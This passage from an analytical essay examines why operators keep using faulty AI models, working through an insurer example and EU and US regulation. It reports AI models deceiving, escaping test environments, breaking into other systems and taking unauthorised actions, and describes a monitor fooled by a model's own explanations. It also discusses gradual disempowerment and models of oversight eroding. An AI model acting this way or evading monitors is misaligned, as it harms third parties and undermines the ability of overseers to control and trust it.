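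Outside reviewers also doubt how much the current tests can rule out. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's safety case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of AI models. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models' misbehaviour was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much harm. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review relied on Anthropic's own account. METR had much more access to the company's data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the risks of automating AI research. It agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed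 Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

If a model is safe mainly because its abilities are limited, an operator can still depend on it after the reason for trusting it is gone. The insurer can keep most of its prompts and habits when it moves to the next version, but it can't assume that version is also too weak to do much harm. There is also no agreed way to check whether it is. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

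OpenAI has provided the best evidence against this premise. In September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had found high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the task without checking back. No customer had built anything on the model, so nobody outside the company had to switch away from it. For GPT-6 Astra and similar models, OpenAI had also introduced an alignment test that could block even internal use.

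Tests like these should reduce the number of unsafe models that reach operators, and the faults operators do encounter will mostly be ones the tests missed or the developer considered tolerable. The premise is therefore well supported for faults that are rare or appear only in unusual conditions. Common faults, including the insurer's false exclusions, usually show up early if anybody looks for them.

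This creates a problem for the comparison with couples. Deciding before moving in protects people partly because it screens out bad matches, but it can screen out only the faults they can detect in time. If no test would have revealed a fault, a hospital that tests a model for a year before building its records system around it is no safer from that fault than one that slid into using it. Deciding before depending on a model therefore helps most with faults that a reasonable trial would find. For other faults, an operator can only try to keep it practical to correct the model or stop using it.

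### Who bears the harm

The parallel with couples is weakest here. Someone who stays with an aggressive partner suffers much of the harm, which is a strong reason to leave even when leaving is hard, whereas the insurer's managers lose nothing when a policyholder gives up a valid claim.

Deployers may even gain from a fault. If one letter in fifty cites a false exclusion, the insurer sends 4,000 such letters a year. If one recipient in ten then gives up a claim worth $1,500, policyholders lose $600,000 a year, and the insurer keeps it. With a 10% chance each year that a regulator finds out and fines the insurer $5 million, the expected fine is $500,000 a year. The insurer still comes out $100,000 a year ahead on average, so it has no financial reason to switch developers even if switching is free. If the chance of being caught were 20%, the fault would cost the insurer $400,000 a year on average,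 and it would recover the $396,000 cost of switching within a year.

The manager who decides whether to replace a model may bear even less of the harm than the organisation does. To replace it, the manager has to ask for the money now and perhaps admit a mistake. If the manager keeps it, the harm may become public only after they have changed jobs. If most competitors use the same model, the manager can also say that everybody made the same choice.

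Developers face a similar temptation. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises meant to teach the model to respect limits, for instance by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. Employees found the version without the exercises much more usable, and safety tests showed only a small difference between the two, so Anthropic chose that version. It now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. Nobody knowingly accepted a dangerous model for convenience, but employees notice an annoying model every day, whereas the owners of the 15 systems that installed the malicious package had no part in the decision.

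Each partner in a couple has interests and can object, ask for changes or leave. A model has no recognised say in whether an operator keeps it, although a model that helps to evaluate or choose its successor could influence the result. The insurer's policyholders have the most at stake in its case, but they also have no say beyond complaining or switching insurers.

The premise fails when the operator is the main victim. If a firm's AI agent keeps deleting the firm's sales records, the firm bears nearly all the harm and has a strong reason to act. The premise also fails where injured people can identify the cause and sue, as families have done over GPT-4o. It is most likely to hold where the harm is spread thinly over many people who don't know that a model was involved.

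### Whether correction is cheaper

A developer can patch, restrict or withdraw every copy of a hosted model at once, because the model runs on computers the developer controls. OpenAI did this when it replaced the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in about a day. Couples counselling, by contrast, needs both partners to cooperate and can't repair every marriage at once.

Developers can also strengthen the protections around a model. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. An operator that can fix a fault this way does not need to leave, so this premise is the most likely to be false.

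Corrections don't always work. Anthropic tested another safeguard, which reviews an agent's actions one at a time and stops dangerous ones. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions in the worst incident, but only 7% of the actions of an internal research model that had broken into other companies' accounts. A separate monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's explanation that nothing around it was real, which was the fault that needed correcting. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%.

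A partial correction can also make an operator less likely to leave. Suppose the insurer spends $60,000 on software that catches 95% of the false exclusions, reducing them from 4,000 a year to 200. Replacing the model would now prevent only a twentieth as much harm as before, but it would cost at least as much. This is a good result if the remaining 200 letters are tolerable. But if the software catches the obvious errors and misses the most damaging ones, the insurer will be more comfortable keeping a model that an outside judge would still reject.

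Nobody can correct every copy of a model once its developer has released the weights. Samaa TV reported that when OpenAI delayed an open model for more safety tests, Sam Altman said that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back". Operators can still filter a released model's output or train it further, but each has to do so separately, and some won't hear about a fault.

A cheap correction also helps only if the operator is willing to make it. In the example with the 10% chance of a fine, the insurer makes money from the false exclusions, so it wouldn't install the $60,000 filter unless somebody required it to. If the fourth premise holds strongly, the fifth may not matter much.

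### The result by level of exit

Developers often retire hosted models after a year or two, whether or not operators want to keep using them. This limits how long an operator can be locked in to a single version, but it doesn't make it easier to leave the developer or stop using AI.

| Level of exit | What keeps the operator there | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a version | Retesting and some new prompts; the developer may correct the fault or retire the version anyway | Lock-in for months at most, except with released weights |
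| Leaving a developer | Prompts, tools, approvals and staff habits, several of them getting cheaper to replace | Lock-in for a year or more is plausible if outsiders bear the harm |
| Ceasing to use AI | Lost skills, and the running cost of doing the work without AI | Lock-in could last for years if nobody can correct the fault |

The time estimates in the table are rough judgements, because no study has measured how long operators keep models with known faults.

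Even when changing versions is easy, the next version may not be better. Anthropic scored its models from 1 (best) to 10 on how readily they explained away inconvenient evidence. Mythos Preview averaged 2.4, the later Mythos 5 about 4, and Mythos 5.1, which followed it, about 1.6. An operator forced to upgrade from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 would have got a worse model on this measure, and one that waited for Mythos 5.1 would have got a better one, but operators had no way to know this at the time.

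### Faults that several developers share

Switching developers helps only if the next developer's models don't have the same fault. In 2026 several developers reported similar misbehaviour within weeks of one another. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI had disclosed nine days earlier that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says Meta had reported similar escapes. In September METR's president described patterns in such incidents across the industry to a US Senate subcommittee (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

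Models that share a fault can have it to different degrees. Axios reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models. Most came from Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%). When Anthropic reconstructed one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer Claude models.

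A move from 80% to 30% would be a large improvement and still far too dangerous for most purposes. If an operator needs a rate below 1%, and the best model available manages 30%, it can change developers as often as it likes without solving the problem. (These rates come from tests designed to provoke the behaviour, so they don't predict what would happen in an insurer's office.)

Developers' safety practices also differ, which could make some models safer than others. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused some work on new models over safety concerns, while Anthropic insisted that its own measures were good enough to continue. Cotra notes that by late September both had reported slowing some of their training. This convergence may make all models safer, but it also leaves operators with less to gain from changing developer.

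When no model on the market is good enough and nobody can correct the fault, the relevant cost is that of doing without AI. In the insurer's hypothetical bill, going back to human writers would cost about $5.1 million over three years, including wages. That is nearly 13 times the cost of moving to another developer, before subtracting what the insurer saves by dropping the model. The insurer would need a much stronger reason to leave than if a safe competitor existed.

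But an operator can make this kind of exit less drastic by giving up AI for only part of a task. Suppose only a tenth of the insurer's letters refuse a claim, and only those can cite a false exclusion. Three writers could handle them, for about $105,000 up front and $200,000 a year, while the model kept writing the rest. A person can't leave only the dangerous side of a partner, so software is easier to escape in this respect too. A partial exit works only if the operator can tell in advance where the fault will do harm.

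### From costly to impossible

An operator that finds a system too costly to leave could still leave if someone ordered it to or paid for the switch, as the Pentagon's removal of Claude showed. Some researchers worry about a more permanent lock-in, in which nobody could reverse the dependence at any price.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) considers how long institutions could last after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can. Human institutions change partly because leaders die and their successors want different things. A digital institution could keep many copies of an exact description of its goals and compare them to repair any that became corrupted. AI systems that didn't age could go on interpreting and pursuing those goals. The paper concludes that AGI would make it technically feasible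 to preserve a set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

That is a claim about what would be possible, and the conditions are demanding. Somebody would have to build AI systems that reliably pursued the chosen goals, and the institution would need enough power to defeat any challenge. An insurer that can't afford to replace its letter-writing model is far from meeting these conditions. The scenario also fits the inertia theory poorly, because it works most clearly when a powerful group deliberately sets out to make its values permanent, rather than drifting into dependence.

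*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues (2025), describes something much closer to a gradual slide. Governments, companies and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people's work and cooperation. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes and labour, for example, can't ignore them entirely. As AI takes over more of that work, the paper argues, institutions will have less need to respond to people, even if every AI system does what its designers intended. Each replacement may look reasonable by itself, and companies that keep expensive human staff lose business to those that don't. The resulting economic changes can then affect politics and culture in ways that make those changes harder to reverse.

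Parts of this argument are uncertain, because people could still own the companies and vote, and an elected government could tax AI or forbid it in certain jobs. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that these powers depend on institutions that AI may change. Nobody has observed the whole process, so it is hard to say how far voters and owners could resist it.

A shortage of skilled workers could make an exit that one firm can afford impossible for a whole industry at once. One insurer that wants to return to human writers can hire them from elsewhere. But suppose 50 insurers discover the same fault in the same month, each needs 23 writers, and only 200 experienced writers remain in the country. Together the insurers need 1,150 writers, but the 200 available could fill the posts at only eight firms. The rest would have to train beginners, with few people left to teach them. They could probably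 manage this over several years, but the danger is greater for work that can't stop during the training, such as running a power grid.

Exit could also become impossible if the means of correcting AI systems came to depend on the systems that need correcting. EleutherAI has modeled this mathematically for AI systems that help develop the next generation of AI. The model divides their work into cooperative work, which helps people oversee later systems, and uncooperative work, which makes oversight harder. Some cooperative work turns uncooperative by accident, while monitoring and repair counteract this. Monitoring and repair rely partly on AI, so they weaken as the share of uncooperative work grows.

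A much simpler invented version shows why this can produce a point of no return. Let *u* be the uncooperative share of AI work, let *a* be the share of cooperative work that goes wrong in each generation, and let *r* be the strength of repair. Suppose repair needs one AI system to find a problem and another to fix it, and works only if both are cooperative. The share stops changing when the new problems equal the repaired ones:

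*a*(1 − *u*) = *r* × *u* × (1 − *u*)²

If *a* is 4% and *r* is 25%, there are two such points below 100%, at 20% and 80%. The share settles at 20% if it starts below 80%, and climbs towards 100% if it starts above 80%. If *a* rises to 7%, neither point exists, and repair can no longer stop the share from climbing towards 100%, wherever it starts.

EleutherAI's full model has more parts, and most of them are considerably uncertain. In the central estimate, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%, well above the 10% that EleutherAI treats as high risk. Halving the rate of accidental problems would bring the share just under 10%. EleutherAI finds no single moment when people hand over control. In the median failing case, the uncooperative share passes 20% about 1.4 years after AI systems begin to contribute as much to AI development as people do. In the fastest cases, this takes about five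 months.

Those figures depend heavily on the assumption that all misbehaviour tends to reproduce itself in later systems. EleutherAI itself calls this assumption crude and says it isn't true today. It adds that the uncooperative share would stay small if most misbehaviour didn't spread.

Relationship inertia is therefore weak evidence about permanent lock-in. A couple who find it too expensive to separate this year may be able to afford it next year, and their lease doesn't make it harder for anybody else to move out. Exit becomes impossible only when dependence removes every practical alternative or leaves no outsider able to intervene. Ordinary switching costs don't make exit impossible on their own, but they could contribute by delaying it while skills disappear.

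### A study that could test the prediction

The more ordinary prediction is that operators that depend heavily on a model will keep it longer after learning it is unsafe. Researchers could test this when a developer discloses a serious fault in one version of a model and a comparable model without the fault is available at a similar price. They would record how much each operator depended on the faulty version before the disclosure, including the prompts and tools it had built and its months of use. They would then count the days until the operator replaced the model or corrected the fault. If they counted only replacements, they would mistake operators that corrected the fault and kept the model for ones that were locked in.

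A simple comparison would have the same weakness as the studies of leases. Operators that like a model best probably build the most around it, so they might stay longer even if switching were free. To avoid this problem, the researchers could offer a random half of the operators free help with migration. They could also phone a random half, chosen separately, to make sure someone had read the warning, so that some operators got both and some neither. Every operator would receive the ordinary written warning, because concealing a known danger would be wrong.

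| What keeps operators with the faulty model | Effect of free migration help | Effect of the telephone call |
|---|---|---|
| Switching costs | More leave | Little change |
| Inattention | Little change | More leave or correct the fault |
| Preference for the model | Little change | Little change |

About 400 operators would be enough to detect a fairly large effect. If 30% of the operators without help left within 90 days, and 45% of those with help did, the difference would be about three times its standard error. The study should also run separately for different levels of exit, since help with prompts would do nothing for an operator whose only safe option was to hire people.

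That experiment would test switching costs, but not the inertia theory's claim that deciding first makes a difference. To test that claim, a large organisation could introduce a new AI tool in many departments and randomly require half of them to test it and record a decision before building anything on it. If a fault emerged a year later, the theory would predict that fewer of the departments that had decided first were still using the tool uncorrected, even among departments with similar switching costs. Some of the departments that decided first would have rejected the tool at the start, so the researchers would need to count every department they had assigned, including those that never adopted it. Counting only adopters would repeat the problem with surveys that leave out couples who separated before marrying.

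## Deciding on exit before depending on a system

Nobody seems to have run an experiment like that with AI tools, but the Denver researchers have run a related one with couples. *Can Marriage Education Mitigate the Risks Associated with Premarital Cohabitation?* (Rhoades, Stanley and colleagues, 2015) tests whether a course can reduce the risk associated with moving in together before agreeing to marry. The researchers randomly assigned 662 married US Army couples to a control group or to a version of the Prevention and Relationship Education Program (PREP) taught by Army chaplains.

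At the start of the study, couples who had moved in together before committing to marry were less satisfied and less dedicated than the others. In the control group, these couples became less satisfied over time, communicated more negatively, and were more likely to have divorced two years later. Among couples who took the course, those who had moved in early were no more likely to divorce than the rest.

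Stanley and Rhoades later wrote that the course "completely eliminated" the risk, which overstates the evidence. Few couples divorce within two years, so a study of this size could easily miss a moderate difference. The course clearly reduced divorce at only one of the trial's two sites. The researchers also compared its effect across several kinds of couple, which makes a chance finding more likely. PREP, which sells the course, acknowledges that Stanley and PREP's founder, Howard Markman, were both on the research team.

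All the couples in the trial were already married, so it also doesn't test the advice to decide first. It tested whether couples who already had constraints could still reduce their risk, which is closer to correcting a problem than to exiting. The AI equivalent would be an operator that already depends on a model and then adds a filter or trains its staff to catch errors. The result is mildly encouraging for such operators.

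### What an operator can decide in advance

Stanley and Rhoades advise couples to talk, before moving in together, about what each partner expects. They dismiss a conversation about saving on rent as "just logistics".

An operator that only compares prices and signs a contract has handled the logistics without really deciding whether to depend on the model. That decision would also cover which faults would be bad enough to stop using the model, and who would do the work afterwards.

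Under the exit rule, a measure can help by lowering the switching cost or by making the decider bear more of the harm. It can also help people discover the fault sooner. The examples below use the insurer whose model invents exclusions.

| Measure | Example at the insurer | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Written exit criteria | Stop using the model for refusals if more than one in 200 cites a false exclusion | Earlier discovery |
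| Tested standby model | A second developer's model has passed the same tests | Lower switching cost |
| Exit drills | Staff work without the main model for one day each quarter | Lower switching cost |
| Retained human skill | Three people still write refusals one day a week | Lower cost of doing without AI, and earlier discovery |

Written criteria lead to earlier discovery of faults because somebody has to measure a fault to know whether it has crossed the limit. If one letter in fifty has a false exclusion, a check of 200 letters has about a 2% chance of finding none. The insurer should set the limit before it builds anything on the model, since managers who have spent a year on a process will be tempted to call its error rate acceptable. A written limit also leaves a record, so a manager who ignores it has more to lose if the harm becomes public. But written criteria won't help with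 a fault that nobody thought to measure.

A standby model is useful only if it doesn't share the fault of the model it replaces. The insurer would have to test it for false exclusions, because a model that generally writes good letters might invent policy terms just as often. A drill might also reveal more mundane obstacles, for example that the insurer's claims software rejects the standby's output, or that only two of its former letter writers still work there.

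These measures are plausible, but there seems to be no published evidence on how well they work for AI models. None of them makes the insurer pay for its policyholders' losses, so an insurer that profits from the fault has little reason to adopt them.

### What redundancy costs

In the invented bill, changing developer costs the insurer $396,000. Preparing a standby in advance would cost $348,000, because it leaves out the $48,000 for staff to get used to the new model. If testing and adapting new versions of the standby then cost another $88,000 a year, two such updates would bring its total cost over three years to $524,000.

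In return, the insurer could leave in days instead of five months. Its faulty model would send about 1,700 false exclusions in five months. If one recipient in ten gave up a claim worth $1,500, policyholders would lose about $250,000. The insurer would also avoid paying the $348,000 later. With a one-in-five chance of needing the standby during the three years, the average saving is about $120,000, far less than the standby costs. A full standby therefore isn't worth having for this insurer, even if policyholders' losses count as much as its own.

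Keeping some human skill is much cheaper. Three full-time writers, each producing 40 letters a day, could more than handle the insurer's 20,000 refusals a year. If three employees instead write refusals one day a week, or 50 days a year each, they produce 6,000 of the letters and cost $45,000. The insurer could move them to the work full-time at short notice to take over the rest. They would also know what a correct refusal looks like, so they could help check the model's letters.

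A full standby makes more sense where a fault could kill people or a replacement would take years to find. The Post Office would probably have saved money by preparing one for Horizon.

### Exit plans for financial firms

The law requires some operators to plan their exit. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU since January 2025, sets stricter rules for services that support a "critical or important" function. Before signing a contract for such a service, a firm must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace. It must also write an exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move the work to another supplier or bring it back in-house.

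DORA also offers some protection against sliding into dependence. Firms must review at least once a year which of their functions depend on technology, and they must tell their regulator when a function supported by an outside supplier has become critical. An honest review could catch a drafting tool whose output staff had gradually stopped checking.

DORA covers digital services in general, so a model that an insurer rents from a developer probably counts. An open model that the insurer runs on its own computers might not, because there may be no outside supplier to leave. The insurer also has to judge whether writing claims letters is a critical or important function. If it decides the function is neither, the exit-plan requirement doesn't apply.

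Even where DORA applies, it mainly aims to keep financial services running, which isn't always the right goal when a model is unsafe. Most firms must include a switch to backup systems in their yearly continuity tests. A second copy of the insurer's model in another data centre could pass that test but would write the same false exclusions. Contracts must also include a transition period in which the old supplier continues the service. This gives the firm time to move, but if the model is doing serious harm, the firm needs a way to stop using it the same day.

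DORA requires contracts to let a firm leave in certain circumstances, such as when the supplier seriously breaks the law, but it doesn't generally require the firm to use that right. It therefore lowers the switching cost but does little to change who bears the harm.

### Switching cloud providers

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, more directly targets the cost of leaving. Nordqvist (2026), in *EU cloud switching fees end in January*, reports that from 12 January 2027 the cloud providers it covers may no longer charge customers for switching, including for transferring their data to another provider. Until then, they may recover only the costs directly linked to the switch. Customers will still pay ordinary service fees and their own migration costs. They may also pay data charges for using two providers in parallel, which could make a standby more expensive.

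This ban will make little difference to the insurer. Its 400,000 documents are three or four gigabytes of text, and at ten cents a gigabyte, moving them would cost less than a dollar. Nearly all of the $396,000 pays for people's time and approval, which the Data Act doesn't affect. The ban should matter more to companies with huge stores of video or sensor data.

The Data Act probably covers many AI models that operators use as cloud services, although it wasn't written specifically for them. It is less certain what an operator could take with it when it changes providers. Prompts and stored documents should be easy to move. The weights of a fine-tuned model are more difficult, because they combine the operator's examples with the developer's own work.

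Lawyers also disagree about how far the right to switch goes. According to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, it is still unclear whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early or can only have its data transferred. The answer could matter far more than a transfer fee to an operator with two years left on a contract for a faulty model. The Dutch regulator, ACM, has published 52 pages of draft guidance with a 28-question checklist for providers' contracts, and took comments until 6 November (Rijo, 2026, *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says*).

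The rules may also become narrower. The European Commission has proposed exemptions for smaller firms and for providers of custom-made services. The law firm Taylor Wessing says the exemption for custom-made services would cover contracts from before 12 September 2025, but the ban on switching charges would still apply to those contracts. EU institutions were still negotiating the changes in June, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026). Custom-made systems are probably among the hardest to leave, so this exemption would weaken the law for the customers who most need it.

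### Powers to withdraw a model

A regulator that can order a model off the market doesn't have to wait for each operator to decide that leaving is worthwhile. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the act's original timetable, these powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

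Unlike DORA and the Data Act, this power explicitly covers AI models. It works best on hosted models, since released weights can't be recalled. Dependence could also make the Commission reluctant to use it. Suppose 300 hospitals rely on a model and none has a substitute. Withdrawing the model would impose all of their switching costs at once and might harm patients. If the hospitals had tested their exit plans, the Commission could act much sooner.

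The AI Act also requires operators of "high-risk" systems to suspend use of a system and inform the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. High-risk systems include some AI used in hiring, credit and health insurance. The requirement would apply whether or not leaving saved the operator money. But The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reports a provisional agreement to delay the main high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

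The United States has no comparable federal law, but members of Congress have proposed three bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards.

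The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This liability would raise the developer's share of the harm in the exit rule, though not necessarily the operator's.

Blocking a model before release is the closest legal equivalent of deciding before moving in together, because no customer has built anything on the model yet. But it can only stop models whose faults appear in testing. For faults that appear later, the SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt models almost immediately. Most of the Act's other measures would not start for 18 months, and many operators could start depending on new models in that time.

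### When switching costs protect safety

Making it easier to leave could also make AI less safe. A customer who can leave a developer over a dangerous fault can also leave because the developer insists on safety limits, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions. If switching is easy, a developer that imposes an unpopular limit may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. High switching costs reduce that risk, which makes it somewhat easier for a cautious developer to keep its limits.

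Suppose the insurer's developer requires a person to sign every refusal, which costs the insurer $100,000 a year, and a rival developer does not. Over three years, moving to the rival would save the insurer $300,000 but cost policyholders another $1 million in wrongly refused claims. If the insurer expects to bear 5% of that harm, or $50,000, it gains $250,000 by moving, before paying to switch. It would therefore stay with the cautious developer if switching cost $396,000, but leave if coding agents reduced that to $236,000.

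In this example, easier switching makes things worse. The objection is therefore strongest where customers dislike a limit and other people benefit from it. It is weaker where the main victim of an unsafe model is the customer, who then has good reason to move to a safer one.

But switching costs would make it just as hard for customers to leave if they objected to a developer weakening its limits. In Burnat and Davidson's model, developers spend less on safety when their customers are locked in. Switching costs also protect a cautious developer only from losing existing customers, since new ones can choose a more permissive developer from the start. Relying on switching costs therefore means trusting a developer to stay cautious when its customers have little power to make it do so.

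The usual reply is that rules should apply to every developer. If the law required a signature on every refusal, whichever model the insurer used, the insurer would save nothing by moving to the rival and would stay even if switching were free. Making the insurer pay for more of the harm could also work. If it paid for 10% instead of 5%, it would gain only $200,000 by leaving, which is less than the reduced switching cost. If switching were free, it would have to pay for at least 30% before leaving stopped being profitable.

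This reply is convincing for limits that lawmakers have adopted and can enforce. It is less convincing when a developer wants to be more careful than the law requires, because its customers can still leave for one that only meets the minimum. Some customers could also run open models themselves or switch to developers in countries without such rules. The government may also be the customer that objects to the limits, as in the Pentagon dispute. It is unlikely to impose on every developer a restriction that it has just punished one developer for requesting.

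Lower switching costs are therefore safer when they come with minimum standards or greater liability. Regulators could also make some switches easier than others. For example, the insurer's regulator might approve a replacement within two weeks if it had passed a test for false exclusions and kept the human signature, but take the usual four months to review any other model. The insurer could then leave a faulty model quickly, but switching to escape a useful limit would be harder. The regulator would have to know which faults to test for and update the test as new ones appeared.
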